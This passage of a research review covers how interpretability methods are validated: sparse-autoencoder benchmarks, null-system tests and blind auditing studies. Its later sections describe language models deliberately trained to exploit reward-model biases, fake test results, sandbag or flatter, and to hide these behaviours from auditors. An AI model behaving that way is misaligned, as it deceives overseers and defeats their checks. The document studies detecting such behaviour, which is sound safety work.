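Researchers usually compare SAEs on real models with a collection of tests called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used planted features to check whether a better score on some of these tests means better recovery. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types and seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of three tests:

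- **Sparse probing** tries to identify a concept from a few latents.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents most closely tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms a classifier for that class more than classifiers for similar ones.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that relies on an irrelevant cue, such as gender when identifying doctors, and checks whether switching off latents removes the bias.

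The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents to identify a single planted feature, and the other tests switched off 10, 100 or 500 latents.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR gave higher scores to worse SAEs when it switched off 500 latents. When it switched off 10, a more favorable setting, it still ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin had built from the planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. TPP correlated better with the MCC when its task involved features so rare that the SAEs weren't expected to learn them, which suggests that TPP was measuring something other than how well the SAEs had learned those features.

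These results could be specific to the artificial data, since SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the planted features. But TPP and SCR also failed a simple test on the language model Gemma, where their scores at the 500-latent setting fell as training continued. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

Sparse probing did better, but with 16 latents it barely distinguished the trained SAEs. Nearly all of them identified single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A version that used 113 data sets instead of 5 was the most reliable score on real activations, but it still had trouble ranking similar SAEs.

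Chanin couldn't check the editing score or the automated descriptions against planted features, because both need features that mean something in ordinary language. The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones on both measures, so such a check would be especially useful.

### When recovery is possible

Two theoretical papers from June 2025 examine when an SAE can recover the true features. Chen and colleagues proved that the feature directions are identifiable, apart from order, length and splitting, if each input contains only a few features, each feature is reasonably strong when present, the directions are nearly at right angles, and features rarely occur together. The last condition requires that, for any two features, the share of the first one's appearances that include the second is well below $1/\sqrt{m}$.

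In a simulation with 256 features, that limit is 1/16, or about 6 percent, and recovery collapsed as the overlap approached it. Chen and colleagues also proved that a simplified version of their own training method recovers all the features under suitable conditions.

The limit, which is 1.8 percent for 3,200 features, is a useful but rough guide to the other experiments. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, each feature accompanied any other 0.6 percent of the time, and TopK succeeded. When frequencies varied, the most common features accompanied others up to 6 percent of the time, and TopK missed more than half of the features. The other three types failed even when all features were equally common, so recovery also depends on the training method. Hierarchical features far exceed the limit, since "dog" is present every time "golden retriever" is.

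Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that SAEs generally can't recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and two of them point in opposite directions:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
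| True strength | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Strength the SAE returns | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

Features 2 and 3 mostly cancel out, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2). The SAE wrongly assigns the highest strength to feature 1 and zero strength to feature 3. No other method could do better from these activations alone, because true strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activations. The same ambiguity exists between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the slot-machine model.

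The SAE in this example has all three directions right, so its MCC would be 1. Its mistake is in the strengths, which the MCC ignores. Cui and colleagues require both directions and strengths to be correct, which partly explains why their conditions are so strict. They proved that the problem disappears in the limit where features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, because there is then nothing to cancel. The true directions are then also the only optimal solution. TopK's success with 20 active features shows that an SAE can recover directions under much less extreme conditions, even if the strengths are unreliable.

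### Finding the same features twice

Without planted features, researchers can at least check whether a second SAE learns the same latents. Chanin cites an earlier study in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30 percent of their features. Chen and colleagues found that TopK was the least consistent of three methods across seeds on a real language model, although it was the most successful type in the test with 3,200 planted features. SAEs with the standard penalty were more consistent.

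Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) with a reference trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared if it and its partner in the reference had a cosine above 0.7 both for the pattern that activates them and for their direction in the reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, the percentages were:

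| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so similar performance again did not imply similar features. Looser matches could be meaningless, as in one pair with a moderate cosine similarity that matched a latent for medical words to a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

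It is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the amount of data. A natural control would be a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from a different seed. If two such SAEs shared only 30 percent of their latents, 29 percent would be about the highest agreement to expect. The runs also appear to have started from the same random weights, because two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs. Shared starting weights would make agreement more likely, especially since Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions stay close to their starting points early in training.

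Two SAEs can disagree without either being wrong. If a model has 16,000 features and each SAE has room for 4,000, they could find different features that are all real. Ghosh and colleagues also mention a 2026 study that found that unstable latents tend to fall within the same small subspaces from run to run. In that case, researchers could report the subspace without claiming to have identified the individual directions. Two SAEs could also make the same mistake, such as absorbing "golden retriever" in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that they are correct.

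### Do real activations look like this?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend artificial data as a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when activations really are sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument holds only if real activations are at least as difficult for an SAE as artificial ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some real features may not be single directions, and that nobody knows how many features a model has or how strongly those features are correlated.

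SAEs became popular largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers explained by superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this explanation is mostly mistaken. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while another 7 percent have two related jobs. A neuron that seems to respond to a random mixture has often expanded gradually to cover related things. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

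If that is right, planting thousands of unrelated directions at random imitates a real network poorly. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and notes that the percentage depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. The tools can also mislead, as they did with one neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. Its jobs seemed unrelated until a closer look showed that it was often predicting the word "boat".

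Shone and Dunlap reported related evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), from work in a fellowship program at Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The finding is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron that rarely contributes two concepts at once may still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

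Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, which may not be easy to interpret even if most neurons are. Shone and Dunlap explain in a companion piece that each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. A language model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so part of the stream is a sum of more directions than the stream has dimensions.

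It is less clear whether that sum is sparse. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse. The LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the paper's figures came from one model, and ran tests on 23. For each word or part of a word, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model had to keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The share fell from 38 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold. By comparison, only 0.2 percent of the features in SynthSAEBench are active at a time. Many neurons may contribute to a single concept, so active concepts could be much rarer than active neurons. If they aren't, real activations are far less sparse than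 the ones in these tests, and recovery could be harder than the tests suggest.

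## Running a method on a network with nothing to find

Suppose a method reports a sentiment feature in every network it examines. It would get a perfect score in a recovery study that used only networks with a planted sentiment feature. The study also needs a null system, which lacks the mechanism the method is meant to find. Cognitive modelers use a player who presses buttons at random as a null system, and neuroscientists have scanned a dead fish for the same purpose.

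### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes, called voxels, and tested whether the signal in each rose while the salmon was facing a photograph.

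Sixteen voxels passed the test, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. Each test had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, so about eight voxels should pass by chance. Neighboring voxels also have similar noise, so false positives clump together and look like active regions. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant.

The standard software already offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In a fuller version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues checked brain-imaging studies from five journals in 2008 and reported that only 60 to 75 percent of those in each journal had used a correction.

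### Film reviews and a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. At each layer, they checked whether the main directions of variation correlated with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the usual 0.05 level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

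The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they expect it would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations, and each word gets similar activations every time it appears. A probe can therefore learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews even if the network's layers contribute nothing.

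A comparison with guessing can't separate this information from anything BERT has learned. The paper therefore proposes a comparison with randomized copies of the network. The researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network to get a score $T$, then repeats it on $B$ randomized copies to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

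Suppose a probe on the trained network is 80 percent accurate, and probes on 2 of 99 randomized copies do at least as well. Then $p = 3/100$. If training had made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it would have a 3 percent chance of ranking in the top three.

The test works with any number of copies, but with 99 the p-value can't go below 0.01. That is too high if the researcher tests each of BERT's 12 layers, because the simplest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The researcher could use at least 239 copies, or do a single test that compares the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each copy.

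The researchers tried their test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomized copies each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers did show a growing advantage, so a more sensitive experiment might detect one.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
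- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The copies kept the model's trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, and randomized the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, and the trained model's final layers clearly did better than that. The later layers had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

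### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the random seed, the sample of data or the number of tests | The salmon's 16 voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Fitting the ordinary reward learner to a player who prefers the left-hand machine |
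| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | The thousands of explanations of a network trained on XOR |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Concluding that BERT computes sentiment because a probe can predict it |

The random BERT experiment combines estimation error with a mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null systems can expose many mismatches. But two contradictory explanations could both beat every random copy, so neither approach solves non-identifiability, which the paper presents as the deepest problem.

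### Choosing what to randomize

A null system should keep everything that might explain the result except the thing the researcher wants to test. Different nulls therefore answer different questions:

| Null | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Whether the architecture and the input could produce the result without any training |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Whether the result was already present in the word embeddings |
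| One re-initialized block in a trained network | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| Shuffled labels | Whether the analysis finds a pattern even when the labels are meaningless |
| A partly trained checkpoint | Whether the result appeared before the network learned the task |

A null is too easy to beat if it removes too much of the data's structure. *PhysSAE* (2026) looked for physical concepts in networks trained to solve equations that describe how a quantity varies over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across positions destroys its smoothness, so every concept in the data easily beat the shuffled version. But an untrained network also computes many smooth functions, so beating this null doesn't show that a network learned the concept in training. *PhysSAE* therefore compared each result with the 95th percentile of results from a set of null networks,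 five of them untrained and the others trained on different equations.

Testing one untrained copy is not enough either. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) used a method that represents a small network's activity as a geometric structure. For one architecture, 5 of the 12 structures from untrained networks were larger than the corresponding ones from the trained network, and their sizes varied greatly with the random seed. A researcher who tested only one untrained copy could have concluded either that training enlarges these structures or that it does not.

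### Saliency maps that ignore the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. In this early and influential study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, they randomized an image-recognition network's weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with those from the original network.

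Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to each pixel, changed substantially, as did maps from a method called GradCAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a map might conclude that the network had used the bird to reach its answer.

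Other methods gave mixed results. Some multiply each pixel's value by its gradient. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so their product is 0 whatever the network has learned, and the map always shows the digit's shape. With random weights, these maps still looked right, but they no longer matched the trained network's maps on whether a given pixel counted for or against the answer.

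Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image, although these networks had learned nothing that would help with new images.

These results depend partly on the images. When a picture contains one obvious object, a good map and an edge detector will both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for a random network looked different, so it passed this version of the test, as did plain gradients. The 2018 result is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation's maps are always independent of the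 network.

### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomized the task instead of the network. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags used in the real task, so "cat" might have tag 17 in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only memorize which tag belongs to which word.

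The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity:

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

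The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the small neural network memorizes so well that its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The last two rows show why a study may need more than one null. On real tags, the probe on layer 2 barely beats the one on the untrained network. But the results on random tags show that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so the layer 2 probe is probably using something else that ELMo learned. The comparison with the untrained network alone might suggest that training added almost nothing.

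Control tasks rest on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompting-based probe scored 74 percent on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. If a network's activations encode the identity of the current word, random tags are easier to learn, so a high control score may partly reflect the network and not just the probe.

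Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to more specific concerns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do using only position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, so they had used information other than position.

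### Random circuits in a trained network

A circuit needs a different comparison, because the claim is that a few parts of a trained network matter more than the rest. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) kept the trained weights and drew random circuits from the same network for comparison. They also tested whether each proposed circuit performed as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retained any trace of the ability, and whether the circuit had unnecessary edges. To judge whether an edge was necessary, they compared the effect of removing it with that of removing an edge from a randomly added path.

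| Circuit | Performs like the full model | Leaves no trace of the ability elsewhere | Has no unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Induction (continuing a repeated phrase) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Docstring | No | No | Yes |
| "John and Mary" | No | No | No |
| Greater-Than | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the first two columns means only that the test detected no problem, and too little data would also produce a "yes". Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a real problem. The compiled circuits, whose mechanisms are known, passed every test, which is reassuring.

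The published circuits did better in the comparison with random circuits. The "John and Mary" and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. But even random circuits this large are easy to beat. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit that keeps each edge with probability 0.9 will keep all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. A circuit can therefore beat this null and still be far from exact. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20 percent of those in the "John and Mary" circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

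Knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than knocking out the whole model when the replacement signals came from another input. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to evaluate the circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomized versions of them. One version was the model as it was before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. Some of these versions kept the trained embeddings.

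For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study by Anthropic found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer transformer.

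Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model on noise, giving each word a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores fell to near chance, so the scoring procedure can return a negative result, though randomizing the weights alone did not produce one.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum of features, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces

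$$Wx = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j)$$

The directions have changed, but the strengths $a_j$ are the same, so they are still sparse. An SAE could find real features of the text in this output even though the layer had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found that the outputs of a small random network with a nonlinear step looked sparser than its inputs, even when the inputs were noise. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

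The latents in trained and random networks did differ in a way that the scores didn't capture. In random networks, many latents responded to only one or a few words, which makes them very easy to describe. Bloom, an interpretability researcher, mentions the same pattern in Anthropic's test on random weights, where features responded to single words such as "file". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread across words. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones.

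Some methods do return almost nothing from a random network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in small groups of a model's own dimensions. In untrained versions of two models, none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold, and in an untrained version of a third, 11 did. The paper attributes the remaining signal to similarities between word embeddings that survive random layers. It used only one random copy of each model, but the difference from the trained versions was large.

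### Is a finding in a random network false?

A random network's activations still contain information about the input, and its architecture determines how that information spreads. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a randomly initialized image network can learn to remove noise or fill in missing parts using a single picture, because its structure already suits images. A method that finds something in a random network may therefore be right.

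Whether success on a random network counts against a method depends on what the method claims to have found. If a probe predicts sentiment equally well from BERT and from its random copies, the result shows that a probe can read sentiment from the activations of all of them, but it doesn't support the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment, because the random copies learned nothing. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) handles this distinction well in a study that predicts human brain responses from language models. It uses random-weight models as a reference for how much training adds, since the architecture, the division of text into tokens and the fitted predictor can all produce some success even when the language model is untrained.

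Similarly, an SAE's success on a random transformer may be a correct result if the claim is that the SAE finds sparse structure in activations, but it is a false positive if the claim is that the SAE reveals what the model learned to compute. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) found that an SAE could detect the effects of fine-tuning a model, but so could a set of random directions. The paper concluded that the effect was real but was not evidence about the SAE's features.

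A recovery study should therefore use a null system that lacks the specific thing the method claims to find. Random weights are suitable for claims about learned computation but not for claims about sparse structure, which require something closer to Heap and colleagues' noise.

Even if the probe did better on BERT than on the random copies, that would not show that BERT uses sentiment to produce its output, since a probe can extract information that a network does not use. Testing whether BERT uses sentiment requires an intervention, such as activation patching.

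## Blind tests of analysts and their tools

A recovery study usually tests one procedure with fixed settings. In ordinary research, analysts choose the model, software and cutoffs and interpret the output, and each choice can change the conclusion. A blind test evaluates these choices too. The analysts, who may be people or AI agents, receive data or a network that someone else has prepared and have to work out what that person did.

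### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, gave such a test to experts on response times. Twenty psychology students had watched clouds of moving dots and judged whether they were drifting left or right. The organizers varied three things:

- **Ease.** On easy trials 20 percent of the dots moved together, and on hard trials 10 percent did.
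- **Caution.** In some blocks, students saw "too slow" after any response that took more than 0.8 seconds. In others, they saw "error" after each mistake.
- **Bias.** In some blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other, and the students knew which.

The organizers assembled 14 data sets from these trials, each comparing a condition A with a condition B. The two conditions could differ in any combination of ease, caution and bias, and in one data set they did not differ. For each data set, the teams had to decide whether each of these was higher in A, higher in B or the same. They had to decide the same for non-decision time, the time a person spends seeing the dots and pressing the button, which the organizers had not tried to change. Each team therefore gave 56 answers. The teams knew what the task was and that the data came from real people, but not what the organizers had manipulated.

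No two of the 17 teams used the same method. Five used a simple diffusion model, and five used the full version, in which quantities such as the drift rate also vary from trial to trial. Another five used the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA). The last two fitted no model and instead used their years of experience with how these models behave to interpret summaries such as accuracy and typical response times.

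The teams got 71 percent of the answers right on average, with scores from 62 to 84 percent. "No difference" was the right answer to 29 of the 56 questions, so a team that always gave it would have scored 52 percent. The best score came from EZ2, a set of simple formulas for estimating the parameters of the simple diffusion model. It missed four differences and reported five that the organizers had not created.

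Teams that used the same kind of model mostly agreed, but teams using simple diffusion models and teams using the LBA gave the same answer only 62 percent of the time. When the organizers had manipulated caution, the diffusion teams tended to report a false change in non-decision time as well, while the LBA teams often reported a false change in ease.

The LBA teams had the lowest average, 66 percent, but the model may not be the only cause. Two of those teams assumed that each data set contained only one manipulation unless the evidence for another was extremely strong, but ten of the 14 data sets contained two or three. These two teams missed 16 and 17 of the 27 intended differences, more than any other team. An ordinary recovery test of the LBA would not have revealed this problem, because it came from the analysts' assumption.

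### An uncertain answer key

A researcher who simulates a participant can raise the threshold by a known amount and keep everything else the same. Dutilh and colleagues knew only what they had shown and told the students, so they had to assume selective influence, meaning that each manipulation changed only what it was meant to change.

When students were aiming for accuracy, making one direction more common didn't measurably bias their responses. Three data sets were supposed to contain this bias, and most teams didn't report it there. These teams were marked wrong, although they had probably described the data correctly.

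The instruction to be accurate may have had the opposite problem and changed too much. Students might also have tried harder, which would look like an easier task, or double-checked the button before pressing it, which would add non-decision time. Contributors raised both possibilities before submitting their answers, so Dutilh and colleagues scored the teams again under each assumption:

| What the accuracy instruction changes | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | LBA | No fitted model |
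|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only (original key) | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The second row omits three data sets in which ease and caution changed in opposite directions. The ranking depends on the key. EZ2, which originally ranked first, fell from 84 to 68 percent under the last key. The simple diffusion model did at least as well as the full version under all three keys, and Dutilh and colleagues concluded that simpler models and methods are sufficient for standard experiments. They caution that every data set had just two conditions, and they expect complex models to do better in more complex designs.

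Using real participants makes the correct answers less certain, but it lets researchers test whether the fitted threshold rises when people are more careful, and so whether the parameter means what its name suggests. Simulation can't test this, although it can show that software recovers the threshold when people behave exactly as the model assumes. None of the fitted models describes exactly how real people produce the data, so the test also includes some misspecification.

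Blinding matters because an analyst who expects a change in caution can keep adjusting the analysis until one appears. In some earlier studies, researchers reanalyzed data whose published interpretation they already knew. But blinding also makes the test less like normal research, where analysts have good reasons to expect certain effects. Some of the blind teams reported effects in the wrong direction, which researchers with such expectations would rarely do. The teams also chose their own methods, so the results can't fully separate the quality of a model from the skill of the people using it.

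### A game with a hidden objective

Interpretability researchers have run similar tests, called auditing games, on language models trained to have a hidden property. In the best-known one, which Marks and colleagues described in 2025, four teams examined a model without knowing what objective its developers had trained into it. Three teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

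*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained to pursue its objective. The model first learned from documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favored recipes with chocolate, and another opposed advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, the auditor had to discover that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice a single bias such as the preference for chocolate.

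According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task in earlier work depended on access to the training data. The game is therefore weak evidence that auditors could find the objective by examining activations. Four teams are also too few to compare tools. In a different game, auditors who could only question the models could not identify those that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

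### Fifty-six models with something to hide

People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the same audit with different tools. It contains 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Half of the models learned their behavior from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents describing it. Each model was then trained, by one of two methods, not to admit its behavior. One method worked better than the other.

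The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behavior but not which one. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another language model counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text from many varied openings | 58.0% |
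| Chat, plus messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus answers whose first words are supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus answers with activations pushed toward "honesty" | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs for the tool. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, these three techniques did no better than chat. The auditor never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it.

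Tools that use a model's activations gave mixed results. With the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate on document-trained models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on both kinds of model. The best questioning tools beat them overall, so access to a model's internals was not the main advantage.

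A sparse autoencoder (SAE) clearly helped in one case, where the model had a planted hostility to AI regulation. The auditor succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with an SAE, whose latents pointed it toward the topic. Raw text completion with varied openings did better still, with 15 successes. Another model had a planted habit of faking test results, and the SAE's output included latents for programming problems and their input formats, which were closely related to the habit. The auditor failed to use this evidence, asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the habit.

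The way the researchers planted the behaviors also affected the results. Raw text completion succeeded on more than 80 percent of document-trained models, perhaps because it made them produce text like their training documents. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training may leave traces that are easier to read than those left when a behavior develops more diffusely.

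### Asking activations a question

Some newer tools produce plain sentences instead of latents that an analyst has to label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs only on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on models trained to keep secrets.

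In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier tool that examined activations. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal, and the oracle identified them 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. A third test concerned what a model had learned about its user's gender. A simple alternative was to have the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is", and the oracle matched or beat the best methods of this kind on two of the three tests.

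The models were new to the oracle, but the researchers knew what kind of secret each one held. They wrote two questions for each test and used the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know to ask about a secret word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often answer with little basis.

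### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not require a question. It works like an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model with the invented Oxford paper, using an AI auditor. An AI auditor may have read the answer during its own training, which is a new problem for blind tests, so they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know about the original game. The auditor had no access to the tested model's training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that it found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent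 of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help.

The auditor was blind, but the people who prepared its tools were not. They trained the NLA on activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. With an unfamiliar model, nobody would know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, the kind an NLA provides. The change was justified because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones.

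An auditor that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and also giving it an NLA did not help further. When the auditor could search all the training data, it mostly searched the later stages and did worse.

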